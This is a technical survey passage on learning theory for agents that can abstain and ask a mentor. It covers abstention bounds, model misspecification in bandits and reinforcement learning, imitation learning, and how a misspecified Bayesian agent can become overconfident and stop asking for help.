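### When the learner sees a label only by asking

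All these bounds assume the learner sees every label, but a mentor answers only when asked. How much this difference matters depends on whether the exceptions recur.

Suppose the designers know ℓ. The enumeration algorithm can then tolerate exceptions with a small change.

1. Remember every label seen, and repeat it if the same input returns.
2. Count how many of these labels each hypothesis got wrong, and discard a hypothesis after ℓ + 1 errors.
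3. On a new input, predict if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise, abstain.

The nearest hypothesis is never eliminated, because it is wrong on at most ℓ inputs. The learner predicts only when this hypothesis agrees, so all the learner's mistakes are on those inputs. Each abstention adds an error to at least one remaining hypothesis. The nearest hypothesis can have at most ℓ errors and each of the others at most ℓ + 1, so the learner abstains at most (ℓ+1)|H| − 1 times. For 1,000 hypotheses and five exceptions, this is 5,999, about the same as the bound of 6,003 for a learner that sees every label.

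If each exceptional input appears only once, the learner makes at most ℓ mistakes. But if the valve learner starts on 2 January, it asks on that day and the next, sees "closed" twice, and discards "always open". On the following 1 January it wrongly predicts "closed". The mentored learner doesn't see the label when it predicts, so it will make the same mistake every 1 January, whereas a learner that saw every label would remember the exception the next year.

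No algorithm can avoid this. Suppose the learner knows that the caretaker keeps the valve closed on all but at most one date, and it may ask at most 100 questions in total, however long it runs. If every answer is "closed", there are at least 265 dates on which a deterministic learner never asks. If it keeps predicting "closed" on one of them, that date could be the exception. If it keeps predicting "open", there may be no exception. Either way, it could be wrong every year. To bound its mistakes, the learner has to ask about every date at least once. When there are infinitely many inputs and any of them can recur, no learner can bound both its mistakes and its questions, even for ℓ = 1.

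The savings from allowing more than ℓ mistakes are also in doubt. The rule for k = 1 follows the majority because a wrong prediction would eliminate that majority. If the learner doesn't see the label, a wrong majority survives and can be wrong again.

As with D, setting ℓ too low can bring back the confident error, because the original valve learner is the same algorithm with ℓ = 0. With only two labels, the learner again gets no warning.

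### Random checks

An agent can look for undetected mistakes by asking at random, even when it has a prediction. Gangrade and colleagues analyse this strategy for mentor-style feedback, without assuming that the truth is in the class. Their hypotheses are N classifiers that can abstain, including one that always does. The benchmark is the classifier that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes.

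When the remaining classifiers give different answers, the learner asks with probability p. Otherwise, it follows any remaining classifier that makes a prediction. After each question, it discards every classifier that predicted the wrong label. A classifier can therefore make about 1/p mistakes, on average, before the learner catches it. Over T rounds, these questions add about pT abstentions to the benchmark's, and the learner makes at most order N log N / p mistakes.

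With ten classifiers, a million rounds and p = 0.1, there is at least a 95% probability that the learner makes at most about 5,400 mistakes and abstains at most about 101,000 more times than the benchmark. In general, over T rounds, it can make about T^μ mistakes with T^(1−μ) extra abstentions, for any μ between 0 and 1. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on both rates, even if the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

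The random checks would have helped the valve learner. Suppose it asks on 1 January and discards "always closed". It then predicts "open" but checks each day with probability p = 0.1, so after about ten days it asks again and discards "always open" too. Only the classifier that always abstains is left, so the learner asks every day from then on. It makes few mistakes but no longer saves the mentor any work. This meets the benchmark, because neither constant rule is right all year.

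To do better, the class needs a classifier such as "closed, but abstain on 1 January". If the designers don't know the date, they can include one such classifier for each day of the year, which raises N to several hundred. The bound on mistakes grows slightly faster than N.

### Other limits on feedback

In a model called apple tasting, the learner always predicts 0 or 1 and sees the correct label only when it predicts 1. A spam filter works roughly like this, because the user notices spam in the inbox but may never look at blocked messages.

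Suppose that exactly one sender is legitimate. With full feedback, a filter that blocks unknown senders makes a single mistake and then admits the legitimate sender. With apple-tasting feedback, it could block the legitimate sender forever. The filter could instead admit a sender's next message after blocking √T of their messages. At most √T senders can have that many messages blocked in T messages, so the filter admits at most √T spam messages and blocks at most √T legitimate ones. For a million messages, that is up to 1,000 mistakes of each kind, even though the truth is in the class.

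Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, extend the analysis to truths with ℓ exceptions, counted by round. They show that every class belongs to one of three groups:

| Group | Mistakes by the best randomized learner | Mistakes by the best deterministic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Order ℓ | Order ℓ |
| Hard | Order ℓ + √T | Order √(ℓT) + √T |
| Unlearnable | Order T | Order T |

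The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the class, and the rates for easy classes assume at least one exception. The groups are the same as in the realizable case, so a few exceptions never make a learnable class unlearnable. They can still cause a deterministic learner to make many more mistakes. With a million rounds and 100 exceptions, the formulas for a hard class give about 1,100 mistakes with randomization and about 11,000 without it.

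Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues, in *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning*, limit the number of queries directly. Their learner may look at a data stream only S times during a period of length T, and it sees neither inputs nor labels in between. It has to predict throughout, and its regret is its total loss minus that of the best hypothesis. For a class with Littlestone dimension d, they prove that the best possible regret is of order

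T√(d/S),

up to a logarithmic factor. They add that a version with separate rounds gives the same bounds under mild assumptions.

The method divides the period into S equal intervals and queries at a random moment in each. The loss at that moment is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the interval. An ordinary online learner given only these S examples has regret of about √(dS), and multiplying this by the interval length T/S gives the formula.

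For d = 9 and a million rounds, 10,000 queries give a regret of about 30,000, ignoring constants. Halving the regret takes four times as many queries. If S stays fixed as T grows, as with a KWIK abstention bound, the regret grows in proportion to T. This is the worst case over all possible truths. The proof uses labels that even the best hypothesis predicts little better than a coin toss, so it doesn't rule out better results when ℓ is small.

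A learner needs a different query schedule when the environment reacts to its queries. If it makes one query per interval, an adversary can show an uninformative example until the query comes and then switch to a harder one for the rest of the interval. The learner never queries the harder examples and can have a regret of at least T/4. Devulapalli and colleagues fix this by drawing the time of each query from a window that starts at the previous query, and giving less weight to queries that come late in the window. An agent that consults its mentor on a predictable schedule could have the same problem if its environment changes after each consultation.

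### Putting a price on questions

Zhang and Chaudhuri's lower bound applies to learners that must keep their mistakes below a fixed number. If a mistake adds 1 to the loss and an abstention adds c, the learner can instead aim for a low total loss, and it needs no assumption about how the labels arise.

Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, study learners that choose among K experts, each with a rule for predicting and a rule for abstaining. They give an algorithm whose expected cost exceeds that of the best expert by at most

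√(2(c²+1)T ln K).

With 1,000 experts, a million rounds and c = 0.1, the excess is at most about 3,700, or less than 0.004 per round. But their learner sees the label only when it doesn't abstain, the reverse of consulting a mentor. In one of their examples, a voice assistant says it did not understand a question, so it gets no feedback on whether its answer would have been right.

If the learner sees every label, the excess need not grow with T at all. Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, compare a learner that may abstain with N experts that may not. For c below ½, they prove that its expected cost exceeds the number of mistakes by the best expert by at most

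ln N / (2(1−2c)).

Each expert has a weight that shrinks by a fixed factor whenever the expert is wrong. The learner abstains with probability equal to twice the share of the weight behind the less-supported label, and otherwise predicts the label with more weight. If experts with 80% of the weight predict "closed", the learner abstains with probability 0.4 and otherwise predicts "closed".

To see what abstaining saves, let r be the weight share of the experts that turn out to be wrong. A learner that followed a random expert, chosen by weight, would be wrong with probability r. If the majority is right, Neu and Zhivotovskiy's learner abstains with probability 2r and makes no mistake, so its expected cost is 2cr. This is (1−2c)r less than r. If the majority is wrong, the expected cost is

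2c(1−r) + (2r−1) = r − (1−2c)(1−r).

Either way, the learner saves (1−2c) times the smaller share. The saving is largest when the experts are evenly divided, which is also when following a random expert is riskiest. Neu and Zhivotovskiy show that these savings offset the part of the usual regret that grows with T.

For 1,000 hypotheses, five exceptions and c = 0.1, the total cost is at most 5 + 4.3 = 9.3 on average. So the learner makes at most 9.3 mistakes and abstains at most 93 times on average, and its designers don't need to know ℓ. This is consistent with Zhang and Chaudhuri's lower bound, because the bound on mistakes is still above ℓ. Lowering c doesn't change that, since the bound on the total cost is about 8.5 even at c = 0. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) extends results of this kind to bounds that hold with high probability as well as on average.

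Feedback is again the difficulty for an agent that consults a mentor. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's learner lowers an expert's weight after every mistake, but a mentored agent can't do this in rounds when it didn't ask the mentor. With a mentor's feedback, Gangrade and colleagues' random checks can keep both the mistakes and the extra questions to about √T, but both still grow as the run gets longer.

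## How far a small model error is multiplied

A finite class without noise has an error floor of 2D. For an infinite class, such as all linear functions, the floor can be many times D, because the learner extrapolates from the inputs it has seen to very different ones.

Suppose a model treats the flow from a tap as proportional to x, the fraction by which the tap is open. The nearest line gives 0.5 litres per second when the tap is fully open, and the true flow is always within D = 0.01 litres per second of that line. If the flow were exactly proportional, one observation would fix the slope, so a learner designed for exact lines abstains only once. Suppose it abstains at x = 0.01, where the line gives 0.005 but the true flow is 0.015. The learner infers a slope of 1.5 and predicts 1.5 litres per second for a fully open tap, when the true flow is about 0.5. An error of D at x = 0.01 has put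 the slope off by 100D.

A learner that knows D can avoid this mistake by applying the midpoint rule for finite classes to all slopes between −1 and 1. If it abstains only when the surviving slopes give predictions more than 4D apart, its predictions are within 3D of the truth. An observation at x leaves a range of slopes no wider than 2D/x, so the learner abstains again only if the next input is more than twice as large. For D = 0.01, the first abstention requires an input above 0.02, and this threshold doubles for each later abstention. The seventh would require an input above 1.28, so the learner abstains at most six times.

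With one feature, a few more questions reduce the multiplier from about 100 to 3, but with many features the same reduction can take an enormous number of questions.

### The price of many features

Suppose each input has d features, and the model predicts a weighted sum of them. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study a learner that may query any of k arms and sees the exact reward each time. (They write ε for the distance that D stands for here.) They show that at most 4d ln ln d + 16 well-chosen queries are enough to predict every arm's reward to within

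D(1 + √(2d)).

The learner fits a linear function by a form of least squares, so its prediction for a new arm is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. Each reward may be up to D away from the nearest linear function, so the resulting error in the prediction is at most D times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the tap example, an observation at x = 0.01 gets a weight of 100 in the prediction for x = 1, whereas an observation at x = 1 would get a weight of 1. Kiefer and Wolfowitz's classical theorem on the design of experiments guarantees a choice of arms for which this sum is never much more than √d.

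Lattimore and colleagues also show that a learner can't do much better without far more queries. For example, one of a million arms might give a reward of 1 and the rest 0. A space of 11,053 dimensions can hold a million nearly perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, one for each arm, with no inner product between two of them above 0.1 in absolute value. If the weights are the rewarding arm's feature vector, the model predicts exactly 1 for that arm and is within 0.1 of the truth for every other arm.

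This works whichever arm is the winner, so the truth is always within D = 0.1 of the class. But the features don't help the learner find the winner, so it has to try about 500,000 arms on average. If the rewards were exactly linear, 11,053 queries would be enough. For a trillion arms, the construction needs only twice as many features, but the search takes 500 billion queries.

The number of queries depends on how far short of the best arm the learner may fall. For 10,000 features, the bounds are:

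| Permitted shortfall | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 5D | At least 10²¹ |
| 10D | At least 134,000 |
| 20D | At least 11 |
| 285D | At most 89,000 |

The lower bound stops being informative somewhere below 20D, and the upper bound only starts at 285D, so the constants are loose. Both bounds scale with √d, which is 100 here. Keeping the number of queries manageable for every possible set of features therefore requires a multiplier of order √d, though some sets are much easier.

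Lattimore and colleagues adapted the lower bound from a reinforcement learning result by Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019). *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* considers an agent in a maze shaped like a binary tree. With 30 levels, the tree has more than 500 million endpoints, and only one gives a reward. Nearly perpendicular features again let a linear model closely approximate the true value of every state. The agent may still have to try a large share of the endpoints, even if it has a complete map and can jump to any state. Almost any random choice of features makes the problem this hard.

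Du and colleagues prove the same for a model of the transitions that gets each individual probability right to within D. This condition still allows a large total variation distance, because many small errors can add up. They point out that efficient algorithms exist when the total variation distance is small, which is the condition behind ε.

In reinforcement learning, the horizon multiplies the error as well. Lattimore and colleagues give an algorithm for an agent that can sample the outcome of any action in any state, and whose features describe the value of every policy to within D. Its shortfall is at most of order

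D√d / (1 − γ)²,

and they believe that the dependence on γ can't be improved. With 100 features and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 100,000, leaving out constants. Values in that problem range from 0 to 100, so the bound guarantees nothing unless D is below 0.001.

### The same price for a KWIK learner

Lattimore and colleagues' learner chooses its queries, but a KWIK learner must take inputs in whatever order they come. Two lemmas in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) make it possible to derive a bound for this case too.

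Their algorithm gives each input x an uncertainty score,

u(x) = √(xᵀU⁻¹x),

where U is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all stored examples. With one feature, this is x divided by √(1 + the sum of the squared inputs). After a single observation at x = 0.01, the score of x = 1 is still almost 1, so the algorithm treats a fully open tap as unknown. It stores an example only if its score is at least some threshold Γ. If the feature vectors and the weights have length at most 1, it stores at most

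16d ln(3/Γ) / Γ²

examples, however long the run lasts and whatever order the inputs come in.

If a learner abstains when the score reaches Γ and predicts otherwise, the formula bounds the number of abstentions. The other lemma bounds each prediction's error, measured from the nearest linear function, by a statistical part that shrinks as Γ does, plus at most 4D√(d ln(3/Γ)). With ten features, observations as noisy as a coin toss, δ = 0.05 and Γ = 0.01, every prediction is within about 0.1 + 31D of the truth, and the learner abstains at most 9.1 million times.

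The earlier grid for ten weights had a floor of about 2D but allowed almost 10 billion abstentions, even without noise. The new learner's floor is about 15 times as high, and its abstention bound is about 1,000 times lower. A human mentor could not practically answer either number of questions.

### Agents that learn from their own choices

In a linear bandit problem, rewards are noisy, and the agent assumes that each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of its d features. When this assumption is exactly true, good algorithms have regret of order d√T over T rounds, however many arms there are.

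*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that every algorithm with this guarantee can fail badly if the model is wrong about a single arm. Suppose there are a million rounds and about 1,000 arms, nearly all of them clearly worse than the best. To keep its regret near 1,000 times d, the agent can spend only a few thousand rounds or so on the inferior arms, so it must try at least one of them no more than a handful of times. If that arm's reward is changed to make it the best, there is a probability that doesn't shrink with the number of rounds T that the agent never detects the change and its regret grows in proportion to T.

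The exceptional arm is a problem because the agent uses the features to rule out arms it has hardly tried. The algorithm proposed by Ghosh and colleagues first tests the model by sampling d + 1 arms and checking whether one reward follows from the others. If it doesn't, the algorithm ignores the features and learns about each arm separately, with regret of order √(NT) for N arms. This protects against errors that affect most arms, but the test will probably miss a single exception.

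If every arm's reward is within D of the model, the damage is limited. The best possible regret is then of order

d√T + D√d T,

up to logarithmic factors. The second term overtakes the first after about d/D² rounds. With 100 features and D = 0.001, that is 100 million rounds, so the model error hardly matters in a shorter run.

Standard algorithms do not automatically achieve this. A common method, LinUCB, adds a bonus for statistical uncertainty to each arm's predicted reward and picks the arm with the highest total. Lattimore and colleagues construct a case where it fails, which is much like the tap example but with two features. Suppose D is 0.01 and the nearest weights are (½, −½). For the first half of the run, the agent can only choose arms with features (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). Model errors of −0.01 and +0.01 turn their rewards into −0.005 and 0.005, so the agent learns weights with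 the wrong signs, (−½, ½). In the second half, it has to choose between an arm with features (2, 1) and one with features (0, 0). It predicts a reward of −½ for the first arm, when the actual reward is about ½, so it keeps choosing the second, which gives no reward and no information. In a long enough run, the bonus becomes too small to correct this.

Making D smaller doesn't prevent the failure, because the features in the first half can shrink with it. Lattimore and colleagues fix LinUCB by adding a bonus equal to the most that past model errors could have shifted the prediction. The agent has to know D to calculate this bonus, which in the tap example is about 100D for a fully open tap.

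*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that does not require knowing D. It runs about ln T copies of a bandit algorithm over T rounds, or 13 copies for a million rounds. Each copy is tuned to a different level of misspecification, and copies tuned to higher levels explore more. A master algorithm learns from the losses which copy to follow. The regret is of the same order as it would be if the level were known in advance.

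Foster and colleagues also replace D with the root mean square, over all rounds, of the model's largest error among the actions available in each round. If the model is exact except in 100 rounds out of a million, where it is off by 1, this average is √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01, whereas D is 1. For ten features, the extra regret is then at most about 32,000, leaving out constants, which is still a lot for 100 exceptional rounds. The bound based on D would exceed the total number of rounds.

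Their agent does not need D because it sees a loss after every action. A mentored agent would need random checks, or some other signal of its performance, to compare the copies. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) proposes algorithms that return to a safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing regret. A mentor's policy could serve as the safe policy, again provided that the agent can observe its regret increasing.

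### When the best action stands out

A wrong prediction does no harm if the agent still chooses the best action. Let g be the gap in value between the best action and the second best, and suppose every prediction is within cD of the truth. The action with the highest predicted value is then at most 2cD worse than the best one. If 2cD is less than g, the agent that picks this action picks the best one, because every other action is at least g worse, even though the error floor remains in its predictions.

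With 50 features, noise-free rewards and a gap of 0.1, Lattimore and colleagues' method has c = 1 + √100 = 11, so the agent needs D to be below 0.1/22, or about 0.0045. If D is 0.004, the agent can find the best arm in fewer than 300 queries and loses nothing after that. If D is 0.01, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.22 in every round, or 220,000 over a million rounds.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for noisy rewards and a set of actions that changes every round. If D is below a threshold of order g/√d, their algorithm's regret is at most of order d²/g with high probability, however many rounds there are. When D is above a threshold of the same order, no algorithm can learn efficiently in the worst case.

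The algorithm stores only uncertain examples. If it used every example, its confidence interval would have to allow for a model error that grows with √T, and the guarantee would fail. Limiting the number of stored examples keeps the interval narrow. The proof then treats stored and unstored rounds separately. The number of stored rounds is limited, so their total regret is limited too. In every unstored round, the uncertainty is so low that the chosen action falls short of the best by less than g, so it is the best action.

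The theorem's constants make its condition on D much stricter than g/√d suggests. With ten features, a gap of 0.1 and noise like that of a coin toss, g/√d is about 0.03, but the theorem requires D to be below 0.0001. This version of the algorithm also needs g as an input, although Zhang and colleagues show that an existing algorithm, SupLinUCB, gets a similar bound without it.

Another difficulty is that g is the smallest positive gap in any round, so a single near-tie makes it tiny, even though choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal actions loses very little reward. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) instead measures a model's error relative to each action's gap, and cites concurrent work that extends the approach to reinforcement learning.

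What matters in the end is which action the model ranks first, and D can be a poor guide to that. Suppose that there are two arms, with a single feature whose value is 1 for arm A and 2 for arm B:

| Reward of A | Reward of B | D | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.10 | A negative slope, so it prefers A |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 | A positive slope, so it prefers B |

B is better in both cases. In the first row, the agent fits a negative slope whichever arm it tries, so it settles on A and loses 0.1 per round indefinitely. In the second row, the model is more than twice as far from the truth, yet the agent settles on B. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* uses the same pair of features to show that optimistic algorithms can fail. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) is about learning in highly misspecified problems.

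A large gap is especially useful to an agent that has to match its mentor's choices. If the mentor always takes the best action and the gap exceeds 2cD, the agent matches the mentor exactly whenever it predicts. But if the mentor often chooses between nearly equal actions, even a very accurate model will sometimes lead the agent to a different choice.

### Whose states the error is measured on

The factor √d comes from requiring accuracy on every input. Lattimore and colleagues note that it disappears in ordinary supervised learning, where the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. The average squared error after n examples is then of order d/n + D², so more data brings the typical error down to about D. An agent can't rely on this directly, because changing its policy changes its inputs.

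Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out what an average error can still guarantee. Suppose that an agent fits a model to recorded data, then follows the policy that is best according to the model. Costs lie between 0 and 1, with discount factor γ. Compared with any other policy, say a mentor's, the agent's extra cost is at most

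½(c_agent + c_mentor) × γ/(1 − γ)² × (average model error).

Here the model error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities (twice the total variation distance), and it is averaged over the recorded data. The mismatch factor c is the largest ratio of how often a policy takes some action in some state to how often the data include that state and action.

If the data come from the mentor's own behaviour, c_mentor is 1, but c_agent can be very large. Suppose a state makes up one in 10,000 of the recorded examples, and the learned policy spends half its time there. Then c_agent is at least 5,000. If the mentor never visits that state, c_agent is infinite. Ross and Bagnell consider such a mismatch likely in practice, because a model that underestimates the costs in a rarely visited region will lead the agent to go there.

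They remove the agent's factor by collecting data in rounds. Half of each batch comes from the mentor's behaviour, or some other good source of exploration, and half from running the agent's current policy. The agent refits its model to all the data so far and computes a new policy. If the fitting method has low regret, then after enough rounds the best policy found satisfies the bound with c_mentor alone:

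c_mentor × γ/(1 − γ)² × (average model error).

The average is now over the mentor's examples and the agent's own.

For γ = 0.99, the middle factor is 9,900. If the best model in the class is exact except on one visit in 10,000, where it is completely wrong, the average error is 0.0002. The agent then does at most 2 points worse than the mentor on a scale of 100. Under the worst-case measure ε, this model is at distance 1 from the truth, so the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee.

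Ross and Bagnell tested both approaches on a simulated helicopter, using linear models that could not describe it exactly. The iterative method learned to hover, and to circle an axis with the nose pointing inwards, with each of three sources of exploration data. The method that used recorded data alone hovered well with only one of the three. With enough data, the iterative method hovered better than the expert controller that had supplied some of the examples. An earlier algorithm that used the expert only at the start stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to a lack of exploration.

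This approach also makes misspecification visible. If the agent doesn't find a good policy, then no model in the class fits the combined data well, and the designers can see that they need a larger class. The valve learner had no such warning. Ross and Bagnell call Szita and Szepesvári's agnostic version of KWIK-Rmax largely theoretical. It must be given quantities such as the distance between the truth and the class, and the data it needs can grow exponentially with the complexity of the class.

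However, the agent discovers the flaws in its model by acting on that model. Half of its data come from policies that may be bad, in states the mentor would have avoided. That is acceptable in a simulator, and in the real world if repeated mistakes wouldn't do serious harm.

### Copying the mentor step by step

An agent can also learn the mentor's policy directly, without a world-model. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records what the mentor does in each state and trains a policy to predict it. Du and colleagues point out that if the features describe the best policy exactly, an agent that watches an expert needs only a polynomial number of examples, while one that learns by trial and error may need exponentially many.

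Small errors in cloning can still accumulate over a run. Suppose the cloned policy differs from the mentor's with probability 0.001 per step in states the mentor visits. After a wrong action, it may reach states the mentor never visited, where it has no data and may be wrong at every later step. In the worst case, it is wrong on average on about 5 steps in a 100-step run and about 370 in a 1,000-step run. If the mentor could also label the states the agent reaches, and the agent learned to keep its error rate at 0.001 there too, it would be wrong on an average of only one step in 1,000. DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm that Ross and Bagnell adapted to world-models, collects data this way.

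But when the truth is outside the class, there may be no policy in the class with such a low error rate on the agent's own states. In that case, more labels help only until the learner finds the best policy in the class. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines how close a learner can get to that policy from recorded demonstrations alone. The analysis also covers language models, since a model that learns to predict the next word of a text is imitating whoever wrote it.

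The paper uses an approximation factor to compare the learner's error with the smallest error possible within the class. It concludes that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to achieve a factor that grows substantially more slowly than the number of steps, at least in the worst case. Over 1,000 steps, the factor would be on the order of 1,000. This limit comes from computational difficulty, so a learner with unlimited computing power might do better.

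It is not known whether an efficient algorithm could overcome this barrier with interactive access to the expert. A mentor who answers questions during the run provides such access, so settling this question would also settle whether queries can reduce the multiplier on a long task or only supply more data.

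## Whether a Bayesian agent keeps asking when every model is slightly wrong

The pessimistic agent uses its posterior to decide when to ask its mentor. If the top-β set has shrunk to a single world-model, the pessimistic value is the highest value that any policy can reach in that model, so no mentor policy can achieve a higher value in it. Unless this value is zero, the agent can then query only if it draws a different model, which happens with probability below 1 − β.

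A posterior that settles on one model is a sign that the agent has learned something if the truth is in the class, but the posterior can settle just as firmly when every model is slightly wrong. In that case, the agent stops asking while it is still in error.

### Two wrong coins

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent has only two models, one in which the probability of heads is 0.45 and one in which it is 0.55. The agent starts with equal weight on each. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.55 by 0.55/0.45, and each tail divides them by the same number. The log odds therefore move up or down by about 0.2 per toss, in a symmetric random walk.

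The odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. A surplus of 15 heads makes them about 20 to 1, which gives the 0.55 model 95.3% of the posterior and makes it the only model in the top-0.95 set. A surplus of 15 tails does the same for the 0.45 model. It takes 15² = 225 tosses on average to reach a surplus of 15 in either direction. With β = 1 − 10⁻⁶, the surplus has to reach 69, which takes 4,761 tosses on average.

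| Tosses so far | Chance of a single model in the set, β = 0.95 | Chance of a single model in the set, β = 1 − 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 94% |

After 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus is about 100, which makes the odds 500 million to 1 in favour of a model that is no better than its rival. The surplus is a symmetric random walk, so it returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes every level on both sides. The posterior therefore keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong model and near-certainty in the other, and a higher β only delays the first time it becomes nearly certain.

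These certainties can make the agent do worse than its mentor. Suppose a correct bet on a toss gives a reward of 0.9, a wrong bet gives 0.1, and declining to bet gives 0.52. A bet on a fair coin is worth 0.5, so declining is best, and the agent knows that its mentor always declines. While both models are in the set, the agent declines too, because a bet on heads is worth only 0.46 under one model and a bet on tails is worth only 0.46 under the other. When a single model is left, betting on the side it makes more likely appears to be worth 0.54, so the agent bets and gets an average of 0.02 less per toss than it would by declining.

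The agent never asks for help because the mentor's policy is worth 0.52 in both models and the pessimistic value is never lower than that. With β = 0.95, the agent falls about 19,500 behind its mentor over a million tosses. This breaks the guarantee of mentor-level value, although the loss per toss is still smaller than ε = 0.05.

Statisticians have seen the same overconfidence in real data. Yang and Zhu (2018) found in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* that when the candidate models are almost equally wrong, Bayesian model selection tends to support one strongly and reject the others. They attribute suspiciously high posterior probabilities in studies of evolutionary trees to this tendency. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the problem in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where other measures of fit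 showed no large differences between the models.

### Where a misspecified posterior goes

Most results on this question measure a model's distance from the truth by relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). This is the average of ln(true probability / model's probability) over outcomes drawn from the truth, and it is the rate at which the model loses likelihood compared with the truth. For both of the wrong coins, it is about 0.005 per toss.

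Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior is eventually confined to a set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. The set may have several members, and the posterior need not converge to a fixed distribution over them, as the coins illustrate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for much richer classes that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy. Both results assume independent observations from one fixed distribution, which an agent rarely gets.

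In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) allows each observation to depend on the past. His main assumption is that every hypothesis loses likelihood at a rate that approaches a constant. Under further conditions, a hypothesis then loses posterior weight exponentially, at its own rate minus the lowest rate in the class. The squared error of the mixture's next prediction is eventually at most a small multiple of that lowest rate.

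In his example, the data contain ones in blocks of even length, separated by zeros. The hypotheses are Markov chains, each of which predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of previous symbols. They are all wrong, because after a long enough run of ones, the symbols a chain uses don't show whether the run's length is odd or even. But chains that use more symbols can come arbitrarily close to the truth, so the predictions still converge to it.

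Shalizi's conditions link the prior to the true process, and he doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence. With an agent, the data also depend on its policy, which changes with its posterior, so the rates may never settle. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that a misspecified Bayesian agent's actions sometimes fail to converge.

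Even with independent data, the posterior may settle on hypotheses that are far from the best one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data for which the best curve is a flat line at zero. About half of the points lay exactly at (0, 0), and the rest were scattered randomly around the line. Every model wrongly assumed the noise was equally large everywhere. The simplest model contained the flat line and had substantial prior weight, but with 100 points the posterior favoured complicated curves that predicted much worse.

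They trace this to a property that the two coins share. An equal mixture of the 0.45 and 0.55 models predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is exactly right, although neither model is. When a mixture can be closer to the truth than any single hypothesis, the posterior can rest on poor hypotheses whose average predicts well. In the experiment, the mixture was very confident near zero, where half of the points lay, and this more than made up for its errors elsewhere. (The evidence for inconsistency is experimental, and Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove that it continues for ever larger samples.)

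This matters for the pessimistic agent because it relies on individual models and never on their average.

### What survives for the average prediction

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no published theorem that extends the pessimistic agent's guarantees to cases where the truth is close to its hypothesis class but not in it. Some of the ingredients still apply, though, and the rest of this section derives what they imply.

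Let μ be the true environment, ν the nearest world-model, w the prior weight of ν, and ξ the mixture of all the models. The mixture includes ν with weight w, so it gives any data x a probability of at least wν(x). Therefore

ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w) + ln(μ(x)/ν(x)).

A predictor's log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In expectation under the true distribution, the left-hand side is the mixture's total excess log-loss, and the last term is the nearest model's. The mixture's expected log-loss over the whole run therefore exceeds the nearest model's by at most ln(1/w). Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives this bound for sequence prediction when the nearest model's total excess log-loss is at most a constant. The bound also holds for an agent's predictions of what happens under its own policy,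 because the probabilities of the agent's actions cancel in each ratio.

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.51 and the nearest model assigns 0.50, the model's excess is 0.0002 per toss. If w is 0.01, the mixture's total excess is at most 4.6 + 0.0002n after n tosses. A standard inequality then limits the root-mean-square error of the predicted probability to 0.018 over 10,000 tosses and 0.0101 over a million. The nearest model's own error is 0.01, so the mixture's average error stays small when the nearest model is only slightly wrong.

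If the nearest model's total excess stays finite, the mixture's predictions converge to the truth. Suppose the model is exact except at five steps, where it gives a 1% probability to an outcome that is certain. Each of these steps adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the model's total, so the mixture's total excess is at most 27.6 for w = 0.01. The expected number of steps on which the mixture's predictions are more than 0.1 from the truth, in total variation distance, is then at most about 1,380 in an unlimited run.

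A finite total also means that any event with probability zero in the nearest model has probability zero in reality. The query probability is therefore still guaranteed to go to 0, provided that the theorem's other assumptions hold in the nearest model. The guarantee of mentor-level value does not follow in the same way, because it depends on what the mentor's actions would really achieve, and the agent may have stopped observing those actions. A constant error, such as the one in the coin's probability, has an infinite total, so neither conclusion about convergence applies.

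### How long the nearest model stays in the set

A plan's pessimistic value is no higher than its value in any model in the top-β set. So as long as the set contains the model nearest the truth, the pessimistic value overstates the plan's true value by at most the simulation lemma's error bound. A lower bound on that model's posterior weight shows how long this limit on overstatement is certain to hold.

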